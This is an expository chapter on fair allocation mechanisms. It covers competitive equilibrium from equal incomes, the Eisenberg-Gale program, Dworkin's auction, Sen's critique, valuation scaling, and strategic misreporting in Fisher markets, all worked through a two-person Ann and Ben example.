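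The program contains no prices and no rule against overspending, yet its solution is a market equilibrium. To see why, suppose that the designer gives participant i a little more of good j. The sum rises at a rate of Bᵢvᵢⱼ/vᵢ per unit. At the optimum, each good must go only to people for whom this rate is highest, because otherwise moving a little of it would increase the sum. Call the highest rate pⱼ. This number is the *multiplier* of the supply constraint, meaning the rate at which the sum would grow if there were more of good j. Then, as *Finding Fair and Efficient Allocations* (2017) also sets out,

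vᵢⱼ/pⱼ ≤ vᵢ/Bᵢ for every good j, with equality for each good that i receives.

If we read pⱼ as a price, the left-hand side is value per token. Each participant therefore receives only the goods that give her the most value per token. For those goods, pⱼ = Bᵢvᵢⱼ/vᵢ. Multiplying by xᵢⱼ and adding up over the goods gives her total spending:

Σⱼ pⱼxᵢⱼ = Bᵢ × (Σⱼ vᵢⱼxᵢⱼ)/vᵢ = Bᵢ.

Each agent spends her whole budget on the goods that are best value for her, so she has her best affordable bundle. A good with a positive multiplier must sell out, because if any were left over, more of it would be worth nothing and its multiplier would be zero.

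Ann's rate for good 1 is 100 × 80/80 = 100 and Ben's is 100 × 40/60 = 66.7, so Ann gets it at a price of 100. For good 2, Ann's rate is 100 × 20/80 = 25 and Ben's is 100 × 60/60 = 100, so Ben gets it at a price of 100.

Conversely, according to *Matching Markets* (2021), every equilibrium with additive values solves the program, and the prices and everyone's total value are unique. The bundles may differ between equilibria. If Ann and Ben both valued good 1 at 80 points and good 2 at 20, good 1 would cost 160 tokens and good 2 would cost 40, and any way of dividing the goods into two bundles of 100 tokens would give each of them 50 points.

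### Nash bargaining and proportional fairness

With equal budgets, maximizing the sum of logarithms is the same as maximizing the product of everyone's values. John Nash arrived at this product in 1950 by asking what agreement two bargainers should reach. He required the agreement to be efficient, to treat bargainers in identical positions identically, to be independent of the scales on which they measure value, and to stay the same if options they did not choose disappear. The only rule that satisfies all four requirements is to maximize the product of the bargainers' gains over what they would have without an agreement. Ann and Ben would have nothing without an agreement, so their gains equal their values. People who bring their own goods would still have those goods, and for this case *Rational Convex Programs, Their Feasibility, and the Arrow-Debreu Nash Bargaining Game* (2010) finds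 Nash's solution with a market in which budgets are flexible.

Frank Kelly introduced proportional fairness in 1997 for sharing capacity on computer networks, and Cole and colleagues call it the de facto solution there. An allocation is proportionally fair if, for a move to any other allocation, the percentage changes in people's values add up to zero or less. In the original example, Ann values her allocation at 80 points and Ben values his at 60. Giving Ann half of good 2 would raise her value by 12.5% and cut Ben's by 50%, while giving Ben half of good 1 would raise his value by 33% and cut Ann's by 50%. The allocation that passes this test maximizes the product of the values, because a small percentage change in a value is approximately the change in its logarithm.

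The product is a compromise between the total and the position of whoever gets least. The case where Ben values the goods at 60 and 40 shows the difference:

| Allocation | Ann | Ben | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half of each good to each | 50 | 50 | 100 | 2,500 |
| Good 1 to Ann, good 2 to Ben | 80 | 40 | 120 | 3,200 |
| CEEI | 66.7 | 50 | 116.7 | 3,333 |

The allocation with the largest sum gives Ben less than his guaranteed 50 points. CEEI gives him at least 50, but lowers the sum by 3.3 points. For two people whose values add up to the same total, Cole and colleagues report that the proportionally fair allocation always achieves at least 93.3% of the largest possible sum.

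The three ideas coincide only for some kinds of valuation. Eisenberg proved in 1961 that the program finds the competitive equilibrium if values are quasi-concave and homogeneous of degree one. Quasi-concave means that a mixture of two bundles is never worse than the worse of the two, and homogeneous of degree one means that doubling a bundle doubles its value. Additive values meet both conditions, as do the fixed-ratio needs of computing jobs.

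Homogeneity makes people spend their exact budgets in the program. Suppose Ann and Ben divide a single good worth 100 points to each, and Ben already owns something worth 50. In a market with equal budgets, what he owns makes no difference, and each buys half. Maximizing the product of their total values instead gives Ann three-quarters of the good, so both end up with 75 points, and Ben envies her share. Nash's rule would still give them half each, because it counts only what each person gains from the division. The multiplier is now 133.3, and at that price Ann spends 100 tokens and Ben only 33.3. *Approximating Nash Social Welfare under Rado Valuations* (2020) calls such an outcome a Gale equilibrium, in which nobody overspends but some people may underspend.

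### Finding the prices

Walras imagined prices moving by trial and error, a process that economists call *tâtonnement*, French for groping. The price of a good rises when people want more of it than there is and falls when they want less. Cole, Devanur and colleagues (2016), in *Convex Program Duality, Fisher Markets, and Nash Social Welfare*, explain why this heads in the right direction. With additive values, equilibrium prices minimize

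Σⱼ pⱼ + Σᵢ Bᵢ log(maxⱼ vᵢⱼ/pⱼ),

which adds the prices to the logarithm of each participant's best value per token, weighted by her budget. If pⱼ rises slightly, the first sum grows at a rate of 1, which is the supply of the good, and the second shrinks at a rate equal to the demand for it. The slope is therefore supply minus demand, and raising the price of an over-demanded good is a step downhill.

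With additive values, however, a small change in prices can make demand jump. In the case where Ann and Ben have to share good 1, the equilibrium prices are 120 and 80. At 119 and 81, both want only good 1, and their tokens would buy 168% of it. At 121 and 79, Ben wants only good 2, and his tokens would buy 127% of it. Prices that move in fixed steps therefore keep jumping back and forth across the equilibrium. Even at the exact prices, Ben is equally happy with any mix of the two goods that uses all his tokens, so the designer has to choose the one that clears the market.

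*Proportional-response bidding* avoids these jumps. Each participant divides her budget into bids. A good's price is the sum of the bids on it, and each person gets a share of the good in proportion to her bid. In the next round, she divides her budget in proportion to the points that each good has just brought her. In the original example, if Ann and Ben start with 50 tokens on each good, Ann gets 40 points from good 1 and 10 from good 2, so she next bids 80 and 20. The bidding continues like this:

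| Round | Ann's bids | Ben's bids | Prices | Points (Ann, Ben) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50, 50 | 50, 50 | 100, 100 | 50.0, 50.0 |
| 2 | 80, 20 | 40, 60 | 120, 80 | 58.3, 58.3 |
| 3 | 91.4, 8.6 | 22.9, 77.1 | 114.3, 85.7 | 66.0, 62.0 |
| 4 | 97.0, 3.0 | 12.9, 87.1 | 109.9, 90.1 | 71.3, 62.7 |
| 5 | 99.1, 0.9 | 7.5, 92.5 | 106.6, 93.4 | 74.6, 62.2 |

By the tenth round, good 1 costs about 100.8 tokens. The first round happens to have the right prices but the wrong allocation, so prices that look right are not enough reason to stop.

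If values are additive, and the values and budgets are rational numbers, there is an equilibrium in rational numbers. A computer can find it exactly in polynomial time, meaning that the work grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. Chen and colleagues cite a bound on the order of √(mn) × (m + n)³ × L arithmetic operations for n participants and m goods, where L is the number of binary digits needed to write down the inputs.

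That can still be slow for a very large market. Chen and colleagues propose a faster price adjustment, which responds to a forecast of excess supply instead of the current figure. Cutting the error in the prices by a factor of 100 takes roughly 100 times as many steps with tâtonnement, but only roughly ten times as many with their method. Once the prices are close enough, a further calculation recovers the exact ones. In their experiments, the whole procedure ran 10 to 100 times faster than a standard solver.

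Finding an equilibrium can be much harder when values are more complicated. If a participant's value for each good rises in straight segments that get flatter as she receives more of it, the problem is PPAD-hard, which computer scientists take as strong evidence that no polynomial-time method exists.

### Satiation and unwanted goods

The efficiency proof assumes that people can always use more. Suppose Ann and Ben divide one good, Ann wants as much of it as possible, and Ben has no use for more than 20%. At a price of 200 tokens, each can buy half. Half is one of Ben's best affordable bundles, since nothing would make him happier, so giving each of them half is a CEEI, even though it wastes the 30% of the good that Ben has no use for.

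Having Ben choose the cheapest of his best bundles fixes this. The price then falls to 125. Ann's 100 tokens buy 80% of the good, and Ben pays 25 for the rest and keeps 75. The outcome is efficient again, because any bundle that Ben likes as much as his own now costs at least as much. Cole, Devanur and colleagues study markets in which buyers with additive values stop buying once they reach a fixed level of value and keep their leftover money. They prove that equilibria still exist, and find them with a modified Eisenberg-Gale program. Buyers no longer have to spend their whole budgets, so the prices can add up to less than the total supply of tokens.

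A good that nobody values has a price of zero, since at any positive price it would go unsold and violate the second condition. The designer can throw it away or give it to anyone. A useful good can also end up free. If every computing job needs a larger share of the cluster's processors than of its memory, the processors run out first, some memory stays idle, and memory's price is zero. With additive values, a useful good cannot be free, because anyone who wanted it would ask for an unlimited amount.

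Sometimes no equilibrium exists. Thomson credits Varian with showing that if people can like a mixture of two bundles less than either bundle, there may be no allocation that is both envy-free and efficient. Suppose Ann and Ben can each use only one of two goods, and each gets 80 points from all of good 1 or 40 from all of good 2, with smaller amounts worth proportionally less. Because their tastes are identical, neither can have more points than the other without causing envy, and the most they can each get is 40. But giving good 1 to Ann and good 2 to Ben yields 80 and 40, which is better for her and no worse for him. Every envy-free allocation is therefore inefficient, and no prices can produce a CEEI. Indivisible goods cause similar problems, which designers get around with lotteries or approximate equilibria.

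## Setting budgets and scaling valuations

Ann and Ben have each had 100 tokens to spend and 100 points to describe what the goods are worth to them. The designer sets these two numbers separately. A budget limits how much a person can take from the others. The scale of a person's points matters only if the designer adds up or compares points across people, which a market never does.

### Dworkin's island auction

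The best-known argument for equal budgets comes from the American legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who in 1981 imagined shipwreck survivors on an island with plenty of resources and no owners. Each survivor gets the same number of clamshells, which nobody wants for their own sake, and uses them to bid for the resources. An auctioneer adjusts the prices until every lot has exactly one buyer. Anyone can ask for a lot to be divided, and the auction goes on until nobody wants to run it again.

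Dworkin required that nobody end up preferring another survivor's bundle to her own, which he called the *envy test* (Brown 2010, *The Slavery of the Not So Talented*). This is essentially Foley's test, and giving everyone the same number of clamshells satisfies it because each survivor could have bought any other's bundle.

An equal split of everything would also pass the envy test, but Dworkin thought that passing was not enough. Suppose someone trades all the island's resources to a neighbouring island for plovers' eggs and old claret, and hands out identical baskets. Nobody envies anyone else's basket, but a survivor who hates eggs and claret can fairly complain that the baskets suit other people's tastes better than hers. Clayton (2000), in *The Resources of Liberal Equality*, notes that Dworkin therefore treated the envy test as only a necessary condition and also wanted to rule out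 arbitrary divisions. In the auction, the survivor's own bids help determine the lots and their prices.

Prices also define what "equal" means when people want different things. If one survivor takes a stretch of beach and another takes a field, the two shares are equal if the other survivors would have given up as much for the beach as for the field. Dworkin thought that nobody could say what an equal share was without a market. *Freedom, Markets, and Well-Being* (2023), a set of Pomona College course notes, remarks on how unusual this view is, since people tend to blame markets for inequality.

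Finally, equal budgets make people live with the consequences of their own tastes. Clayton discusses Dworkin's example of Louis, who has cultivated such expensive tastes that he needs more than other people to be equally satisfied. To equalize satisfaction, a government would have to take resources from everyone else and give them to Louis. With equal clamshells, he can keep his tastes but has to accept less satisfaction. Ben was in a milder version of this position when he valued the goods at 60 and 40 and got no more than an equal split would have given him. Dworkin would not have called this unfair to Ben, because Ann had to go without whatever he took of good 1.

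The philosopher G. A. Cohen objected that people do not choose all their tastes. In one of his examples, which Clayton reports, Paul cannot help loving photography, while Fred loves fishing, which is cheaper. Cohen thought Paul deserved compensation for his bad luck but Louis did not. Dworkin replied that people should bear the cost of their tastes in both cases, since they do not normally regard their own ambitions as a misfortune. A designer who cannot tell how people acquired their tastes has little choice but to side with Dworkin.

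Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) propose a similar auction in *Virtual Agent Economies*, where AI agents bid on people's behalf and each user starts with the same amount of virtual currency. They warn that more capable agents may still bid more effectively.

### When some people need more

Giving everyone the same number of clamshells does not give them equally good lives. Suppose one survivor cannot walk and has to spend 40 of her 100 clamshells on a donkey and cart. She has 60 left for everything else, while her neighbours have 100.

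The economist Amartya Sen raised this problem two years before Dworkin's paper, in a criticism of John Rawls. Rawls judged how well off people are by their income, liberties and other *primary goods*. Sen (1979), in *Equality of What?*, pointed out that under this rule a disabled person gets neither more nor less because of the disability. He thought the problem went beyond a few hard cases, because people's needs also vary with their health, climate, working conditions and even body size. He considered it a kind of "fetishism" to look only at goods and not at what they do for people.

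Measuring satisfaction does not solve the problem either. Sen imagines a disabled man who is as content as anyone else, perhaps because he has a jolly disposition or expects little from life. Judged by satisfaction alone, he needs no help, yet he can't get about. Sen therefore proposed comparing *basic capabilities*, such as being able to move around, eat adequately and take part in the life of the community. He admitted that combining these in one index would be difficult, and that their relative importance would depend on the culture.

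Dworkin also thought that disabled people should get more than an equal share of clamshells. No auction can move health or talent from one person to another, and he did not want to auction the right to people's labour because that would lead to what he called the slavery of the talented. Brown gives the example of Adrian, a gifted farmer. Everyone who wanted his vegetables would bid for his working time, so Adrian would have to spend most of his clamshells to buy it himself or else work as the buyers told him.

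His remedy was to ask how much insurance the survivors would buy if they all had equal clamshells and faced the same risk of disability. The average cover they would choose determines the compensation, and the premiums determine what everyone contributes. For example, suppose there are 100 survivors with 100 clamshells each, and five of them will need a donkey and cart costing 40. Full cover costs 200 clamshells in total, or 2 per person. If the survivors would buy it, the designer takes 2 clamshells from everyone and gives 40 to each of the five. Those five enter the auction with 138 clamshells and the other 95 enter with 98.

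If each of the five needed 2,000 clamshells instead, full cover would cost everyone's entire budget. Nobody would buy that much, so the compensation would fall short of the need. Dworkin considered this reasonable, because a prudent person would not spend everything on insurance.

But people might buy too little insurance even when it is affordable. Suppose a disability reduces how much a person enjoys each extra clamshell. Someone who only wants the best result on average would then rather have the clamshells if she stays healthy than if she becomes disabled. Sen had criticized utilitarianism for the same reason, because it maximizes the sum of everyone's satisfaction and so gives less to a disabled person in this position. Brown also reports an objection by the economist Marc Fleurbaey, who argued that a government fails to treat people as separate individuals if it bases their compensation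 on an average of imaginary choices.

Brown's own criticism concerns insurance against a lack of talent. Dworkin expected that insurers would pay only people who were *unable* to earn the insured income, not people who merely earned less. A talented person could then take an easier job and still live decently, while someone who could only just earn the insured income would have to work as hard as they could at whatever job paid that much.

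In *Sovereign Virtue* (2000), the book that Clayton reviews, Dworkin replied to Sen that capabilities were not a real alternative to resources. The advice for a designer is much the same on either view. If she can verify that some participants have greater needs, she can give them more tokens, as the American food bank market does.

### Unequal budgets as weights

A designer may also want unequal budgets because of entitlement or priority. One department may have paid for two-thirds of a computing cluster, for instance, or a manager may rank one project above another. Cole and colleagues give each participant i a weight bᵢ and choose the allocation that maximizes

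∏ᵢ vᵢ(xᵢ)^bᵢ,

which is the product of everyone's values, each raised to the power of her weight. The logarithm of this product is the Eisenberg-Gale objective, so a weight is simply a budget.

A participant's *fair share* is her fraction of the total budget. By the same argument as with equal budgets, she gets at least this fraction of the value she places on all the goods together.

The effect of extra tokens beyond this minimum depends on how much people's tastes conflict. Here is what happens with the original values, where Ann values the goods at 80 and 20 and Ben at 40 and 60:

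| Tokens (Ann, Ben) | Prices (good 1, good 2) | Ann's points | Ben's points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100, 100 | 100, 100 | 80 | 60 |
| 200, 100 | 200, 100 | 80 | 60 |
| 500, 100 | 480, 120 | 83.3 | 50 |
| 100, 200 | 120, 180 | 66.7 | 66.7 |

Doubling Ann's budget changes only the price of good 1, because she already has all of it and it is still better value for her than good 2. She starts to take some of good 2 only when she has more than four times as many tokens as Ben, and he starts to take some of good 1 only when he has more than one and a half times as many as she does. If their tastes were identical, any extra tokens would increase a person's share, and two-thirds of the tokens would buy two-thirds of the value.

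The designer cannot let participants choose their own weights. Increasing the weight on a participant's value never gives her a worse bundle, so everyone would ask for the largest budget available, however mild their need. The designer could not tell from their purchases who was exaggerating, since spending reveals only the ratios between a person's values. Because the mechanism cannot get truthful reports of the weights, Cole and colleagues assume that it sets them itself.

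This leaves evidence that participants cannot easily change, such as what each department paid or how many people work in each team. (Some designers also make budgets slightly unequal to break ties over goods that cannot be divided.)

### Putting values on a common scale

Now suppose that Ann reports values of 8 and 2, and Ben reports 400 and 600. A designer who maximizes the sum of the reported values gives both goods to Ben, for a total of 1,000. But only the units have changed, since Ann still wants good 1 four times as much as good 2, and Ben still wants good 2 one and a half times as much as good 1.

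Because only the ratios carry information when nobody pays, Guo and Conitzer conclude that a designer has no hope of getting close to the largest total value unless she first puts everyone on a common scale. They multiply each person's values by a constant so that they add up to 1, and interpret the results as levels of satisfaction, so that anyone who gets everything is 100% satisfied. With a total of 100 points, the formula is

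scaled value of good j = 100 × vᵢⱼ / (sum of i's values for all the goods).

Ann's values become 80 and 20, and Ben's become 40 and 60. The sum is now largest if Ann gets good 1 and Ben gets good 2. Scaling also removes the incentive to inflate every value, although Ben can still exaggerate how much he wants one good compared with the other.

A rule is *scale-free* if multiplying all of one person's values by a constant never changes the outcome. Cole, Gkatzelis and Goel (2018), in *Truthfulness, Proportional Fairness, and Efficiency*, recommend such rules because people's values have no common unit. CEEI is scale-free without any adjustment, which follows from the Eisenberg-Gale program. Ann compares 8/p₁ with 2/p₂, so she buys good 1 if it costs less than four times as much as good 2, as she did with values of 80 and 20. Ben compares 400/p₁ with 600/p₂, and his choice doesn't change either.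 The prices and the allocation therefore stay the same.

### The choice of scale can decide who gets a good

Instead of making everyone's values add up to the same total, a designer could give everyone's favourite good the same value. Suppose Ann and Ben are dividing three goods:

| | Good 1 | Good 2 | Good 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann, scaled to a sum of 100 | 40 | 40 | 20 |
| Ben, scaled to a sum of 100 | 45 | 0 | 55 |
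| Ann, scaled to a maximum of 100 | 100 | 100 | 50 |
| Ben, scaled to a maximum of 100 | 82 | 0 | 100 |

If the designer maximizes the sum of the scaled values, Ann gets good 2 and Ben gets good 3 under either scaling. But good 1 goes to Ben when the values are scaled to a common sum and to Ann when they are scaled to a common maximum, even though neither person's tastes have changed.

A common maximum favours people who like several goods about equally, because their values can add up to more. Ann's total is then 250 points and Ben's is 182. A common sum instead favours people who care mostly about one or two goods, because they can concentrate their points. If each person will receive only one good, a common maximum seems more natural, because everyone's best outcome is then worth 100 points. If a person can receive everything, a common sum seems more natural for the same reason.

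CEEI gives the same prices and allocation on both scales, so the designer doesn't have to choose between them. Goods 1 and 2 cost about 62 tokens each, and good 3 costs about 76. Ann buys all of good 2 and 61% of good 1, and Ben buys the rest.

Neither scale measures how much the goods matter to Ann compared with Ben. Ann and Ben each have 100 points even if the goods are a mild convenience to her and his livelihood depends on them. Adding her 80 points to his 60 therefore doesn't measure their total happiness. The sum of 140 is meaningful only if the designer has decided that getting all the goods should count equally for both.

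Sen makes a similar point about utilitarians who scale people's satisfaction until equal numbers stand for equal social importance. He argues that few people would object to maximizing the sum of such numbers, but mainly because "it says so little". Problems arise when someone also treats the numbers as facts about how well off people are, because people's actual well-being may not match the scale.

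### Adjusted Winner

Some rules compare people's points directly. Steven Brams and Alan Taylor designed *Adjusted Winner* for two parties who have to divide several things, as in a divorce. Each party distributes 100 points among the goods, and the procedure then has two steps:

1. Each good goes to the party that placed more points on it.
2. If one party now has more points than the other, it hands over goods until the totals are equal, splitting the last one if necessary. It starts with the good for which its own points are lowest relative to the other party's, so that it gives up as little as possible for each point the other gains.

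Ann places 80 points on good 1 and 20 on good 2, and Ben places 40 and 60. Ann gets good 1 and Ben gets good 2, so she has 80 points and he has 60. If she gives Ben a fraction t of good 1, she has 80(1 − t) points left and he has 60 + 40t. They are equal when t is one-sixth, with about 66.7 points each.

In Adjusted Winner, people don't spend their points as they would spend tokens. In a market with equal budgets, Ann would keep all of good 1. Adjusted Winner gives Ben a sixth of it because the procedure counts her 80 points as a better result than his 60. A market would produce the same division if Ben had 200 tokens and Ann had 100.

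The result also depends on how the valuations are scaled. If Ann's and Ben's favourite goods were both worth 100, Ann's values would be 100 and 25 and Ben's would be 66.7 and 100. Their totals would be equal after the first step, and Ann would keep all of good 1. Guo and Conitzer mention that the procedure is patented and count it among the practical mechanisms that participants can manipulate.

### Combining equal budgets with a common scale

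A designer could favour Ben by scaling up his valuations instead of his budget, but this is cruder. Suppose his points add up to 250 and Ann's to 100. He then values the two goods at 100 and 150, while Ann values them at 80 and 20, so a rule that maximizes total value gives him both. In a market where Ben had 250 tokens and Ann had 100, Ann could still buy 71% of good 1, worth 57 points to her.

A more useful combination is to allocate the goods with equal budgets and then use a common scale to see how much total value this sacrifices. CEEI achieves the largest possible sum with the original values, and 97% of it when Ben values the goods at 60 and 40. The lower bound for two people mentioned earlier, which Cole and colleagues prove for additive values, is

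(2√3 + 3) / (4√3) ≈ 93.3%

of the largest possible sum.

To prove this, they list the goods by the ratio of Ann's value to Ben's, from highest to lowest. Every efficient allocation cuts this list somewhere, perhaps in the middle of a good, and gives Ann everything before the cut and Ben everything after it. CEEI and the allocation with the largest sum may cut the list in different places, but they differ only in who gets the goods between the two cuts.

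Suppose CEEI gives these contested goods to Ben, although they are worth k times as much to Ann, where k is greater than 1. The loss is Ann's value for them minus Ben's. For any given value to Ben, a larger k increases the loss, but it also lowers the limit on how much the goods can be worth. Under proportional fairness, Ben keeps them only if Ann already gets at least k/2 of her total value from other goods, so they can be worth at most 1 − k/2 of her total. The loss is largest, relative to the largest possible sum, when k is (1 + √3)/2, or about 1.37.

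The following example is very close to the worst case. Ann values good 1 at 100 and good 2 at 0, while Ben values them at 73 and 27. The equilibrium prices are 146 and 54 tokens. Ann spends all her tokens on 68.5% of good 1, and Ben gets the rest of it and all of good 2. Ann has 68.5 points and Ben has 50, for a sum of 118.5. The sum would be 127 if Ann got all of good 1, but Ben would then have only 27 points. CEEI's total is 8.5 points lower, but Ben gets his guaranteed half.

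The bound does not hold for larger groups. Suppose 100 people divide ten goods. Ten are specialists who each want a different good and nothing else, and the other 90 like all ten goods equally. If everyone has 100 tokens, each good costs 1,000 tokens, so everyone can buy a tenth of one good. That is worth 10 points to a specialist and 1 point to anyone else, for a sum of 190. Giving each specialist all of her good would raise the sum to 1,000 but leave the other 90 people with nothing.

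## Checking what a participant can gain by lying

So far, Ann and Ben have reported their values honestly, but equal budgets alone do not give them a reason to. With the original values, 80 and 20 for Ann and 40 and 60 for Ben, each good costs 100 tokens, and Ben gets good 2, worth 60 points to him. Suppose he instead reports 75 and 25. At the old prices, he and Ann would both seem to want good 1, so its price rises to 150 and that of good 2 falls to 50. Ann's 100 tokens now buy only two-thirds of good 1. Ben buys all of good 2 for 50 tokens and spends his other 50 on the remaining third of good 1. By his true values, he rises from 60 points to 60 + 13.3 = 73.3, while Ann falls from 80 to 53.3.

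Ben gains by feigning interest in the good that Ann wants. This makes her good more expensive, and because the two prices always add up to 200 tokens, it makes his own good cheaper. How much he gains depends on what he reports:

| Ben's report | Prices | Ben's true points | Ann's points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40, 60 (honest) | 100, 100 | 60 | 80 |
| 50, 50 | 100, 100 | 60 | 80 |
| 60, 40 | 120, 80 | 66.7 | 66.7 |
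| 75, 25 | 150, 50 | 73.3 | 53.3 |
| 79, 21 | 158, 42 | 74.7 | 50.6 |
| 90, 10 | 160, 40 | 25 | 50 |

His best lie is to report almost the same values as Ann. If he reports more than her 80 for good 1 and less than her 20 for good 2, she will appear to care more about good 2 than he does, and she will get it instead.

Ann is still partly protected if she reports honestly. She gets the best bundle she can afford at the final prices, however those prices came about, and she has as many tokens as Ben. The earlier proofs that she gets at least half of her total value and envies nobody use only these two facts. Ben can therefore take what she gains from their different tastes, but he cannot push her below 50 points.

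Adsul, Babu and colleagues (2010), in *Nash equilibria in Fisher market*, pointed out this kind of manipulation for additive values. Chen, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Incentive ratio*, measured the largest factor by which a lie can raise the true value of what a participant receives, whatever the others' values and budgets. This factor, the *incentive ratio*, is 2 for both additive values and fixed-ratio needs. Ben's best lie gives him a factor of just under 1.25.

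They consider a factor of 2 small enough that people may not bother to lie, since finding the best lie requires knowing everyone else's values and budgets. This is not very reassuring for a small market, where a rough guess can be enough. Ben, for example, gains from any report that puts good 1 between 50 and 80 points, so he needs only a rough idea of Ann's values. The limit also fails in some settings. Chen and colleagues give an example where values rise in straight segments and the possible gain is unlimited. *The Incentive Ratio in Exchange Economies* (Polak, 2016) shows that the gain is also unlimited when people bring goods to trade instead of having fixed budgets, because a lie can then change how much a person has to spend.

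### What truthful rules cannot achieve

Perhaps a different rule could give everyone her proportionally fair value and still make honesty pay. Cole and colleagues note that no truthful mechanism does this, even for two people and two goods. They therefore ask what fraction of that value a truthful mechanism can guarantee to everyone. For n participants, they prove that the fraction cannot exceed

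(n + 1)/(2n),

even if all values are additive. This is 75% for two people and 55% for ten, and it approaches 50% as the group grows.

To see where the bound comes from, suppose Ann and Ben divide 1,002 goods. Ann values her favourite at 1,001 points and every other good at 1 point. Ben does the same, but his favourite is a different good. In a market with equal budgets, each gets their favourite and half of the other 1,000 goods, which they value at 1,501 points in total.

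Now suppose Ann claims to like all the goods equally. The market would give Ben only his favourite and Ann the other 1,001 goods. A mechanism that guarantees everyone a fraction f of their fair value must therefore give her about 1,001f of them. Because her report doesn't identify her favourite, she gets a fraction f of it too, averaged over all the possible favourites. By her true values, the goods she gets by lying are worth about 1,001f + 1,000f = 2,001f points.

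In a truthful mechanism, she must get at least as much by being honest, and so must Ben. But no allocation gives the two of them more than 1,501 points each on average, so f can be at most about 1,501/2,001, or 75%. In a larger group, an honest person's fair share of the minor goods is smaller, but someone who claims to like everything equally is still entitled to nearly all of them. A participant can therefore gain more by lying, and the bound is lower.

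The bound describes the worst case, which involves many goods. With only two goods, a truthful mechanism by Cole and colleagues guarantees two people 82.8%.

The economist Lin Zhou had proved a related theorem in 1990, confirming a conjecture by David Gale. It concerns n people and n indivisible goods, where everyone must receive exactly one good. The designer can use lotteries, and people judge a lottery by its average value to them. If n is at least three, no rule has all of these properties:

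- *Symmetry:* people who report the same values get the same average value.
- *Efficiency:* no other lottery would raise one person's average value without lowering someone else's.
- *Strategy-proofness:* nobody can ever gain by misreporting.

With two people and two goods, a rule can be symmetric, strategy-proof and efficient. Each person gets the good she prefers, and a coin toss decides if they prefer the same one. With three people, the obvious extension is to let them choose in a random order, which is symmetric and strategy-proof but can be inefficient. Suppose three students all rank three seats in the same order, so each has a one-third chance of each seat. One student values the seats at 100, 80 and 0, and another values them at 100, 20 and 0. If the second gives the first her one-third chance of the middle seat in return for an extra one-sixth chance of each of the other two, both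 gain 10 points on average.

Zhou's theorem does not cover Ann and Ben, who can each receive any amount of both goods. The bound by Cole and colleagues adds a measure of how much a designer has to give up, which Zhou's theorem does not provide.

### Why the gain shrinks in a large market

Ben can move prices because he holds half of all the tokens. Suppose instead that two people have Ann's values, two have Ben's, and there are two units of each good. If one Ben reports 75 and 25, the prices again move to 150 and 50, but now the other Ben buys both units of the cheaper good. The liar gets two-thirds of a unit of good 1, worth 26.7 points to him. His best lie is to report about 54 and 46, which gains him only 0.7 points. With three people of each type and three units of each good, no lie gains him anything.

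In general, a participant can gain little by lying if budgets are equal and her report barely affects the prices. The lie does little except get her the bundle that the market would sell to someone with the values she reports. She could have bought that bundle anyway and preferred her own. The idea that market power vanishes as an economy grows goes back to Leonid Hurwicz in 1972, according to Echenique, Erlanson and Vakarova (2026) in *Fairness and incentives in combinatorial assignment*.

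A large number of participants does not by itself limit what one of them can gain by lying. If a thousand more people join but want only other goods, Ben can manipulate the prices of goods 1 and 2 exactly as before. Chen, Deng and Zhang (2011), in *How profitable are strategic behaviors in a market?*, find that the worst-case gains do not depend on the size of the market. The possible gain depends on the share of any one good that a participant can buy. Chen and colleagues, in *Incentives for Strategic Behavior in Fisher Market Games*, show that it shrinks linearly as this share shrinks, and that a group that lies together can raise its value by a factor of at most 1/(1 − s), where s is the largest share of any good that the group can get. If s is a tenth, the group can gain at most about 11%.

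Azevedo and Budish (2016), in *Strategy-proofness in the Large*, turn the argument into a standard for designers. Let φ(t, m) be what someone who reports t gets, on average, in the limit of a very large market where everyone else's report is an independent random draw from the distribution m. A mechanism is *strategy-proof in the large* if, for every true type t, every false report t′ and every distribution m that gives each possible report some probability,

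u(φ(t, m)) ≥ u(φ(t′, m)),

where u is the value to a person of type t. This is weaker than ordinary truthfulness, which must hold in markets of any size and against any particular set of reports. It is stronger than asking for honesty to be best against one expected distribution, because the participant does not need to know which m is the right one.

Strategy-proofness in the large distinguishes lying to change prices from lying that helps even when the liar can't affect them. In a market like CEEI, a participant can gain by lying only if the lie changes the prices. In an auction where winners pay their own bids, someone who values an item at $10 and expects it to sell for $7 should bid just over $7, even if she can't affect the price. Azevedo and Budish classify several CEEI-style markets as strategy-proof in the large. The auctions in which students bid points for courses are not, and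 neither are the other mechanisms for which they cite evidence of harmful misreporting in practice.

The standard guarantees nothing in a small market. It describes a limit and doesn't specify whether 20 or 2,000 participants are enough to come close to it. It also assumes that a participant knows only how the others' reports are distributed. A team that knows its one rival's project is in Ben's position. Azevedo and Budish note that even in a large market there can be knife-edge cases where one bidder who understates her demand moves the price a lot. Echenique and colleagues offer a stronger guarantee, which holds for any actual set of reports close enough to a large economy that the designer has specified, but the designer must know in advance what that economy looks like.

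### Accepting strategic play: the trading post

A designer can let participants bid their tokens directly instead of asking for their values, and accept that they will bid strategically. Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik proposed the classic version, the *trading-post game*, in the 1970s. Each participant splits her budget into bids on the goods and gets a share of each good in proportion to her bid on it. Proportional-response bidding and the credit mechanism of Cai and colleagues divide goods the same way.

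If Ann bid only on good 1 and Ben only on good 2, they would reach the CEEI allocation. But Ann could then move 50 tokens to good 2, keep all of good 1 and take a third of Ben's good. Feldman, Lai and Zhang, in *A Price-Anticipating Resource Allocation Mechanism for Distributed Shared Clusters*, work out a participant's best bids. If she has additive values vⱼ and the others have placed yⱼ tokens on good j, she should bid xⱼ so that xⱼ + yⱼ is proportional to √(vⱼyⱼ) across the goods she bids on. Her last token on each of these goods then adds the same value.

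Ann and Ben have exactly one *Nash equilibrium*, a set of bids where neither can gain by changing their own:

| | Good 1 | Good 2 | True points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann's bids | 83.7 | 16.3 | 56.2 |
| Ben's bids | 46.1 | 53.9 | 60.3 |

Ann gets 64% of good 1 and 23% of good 2, and Ben gets the rest. This is inefficient, because if Ann traded Ben her share of good 2 for a fifth of good 1, she would gain 11 points and he would gain 6.

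In *The efficiency and fairness of a fixed budget resource allocation game*, Zhang limits how bad such equilibria can be. Zhang assumes that everyone has the same budget, that each person's values are additive and sum to the same total, and that at least two people want each good. Under these assumptions, an equilibrium always exists. With two people, its total value is at least three-quarters of the maximum, and Ann and Ben get 83%. With m people, the guaranteed fraction is only on the order of 1/√m. In any equilibrium, each person values her own bundle at least 82.8% as much as anyone else's.

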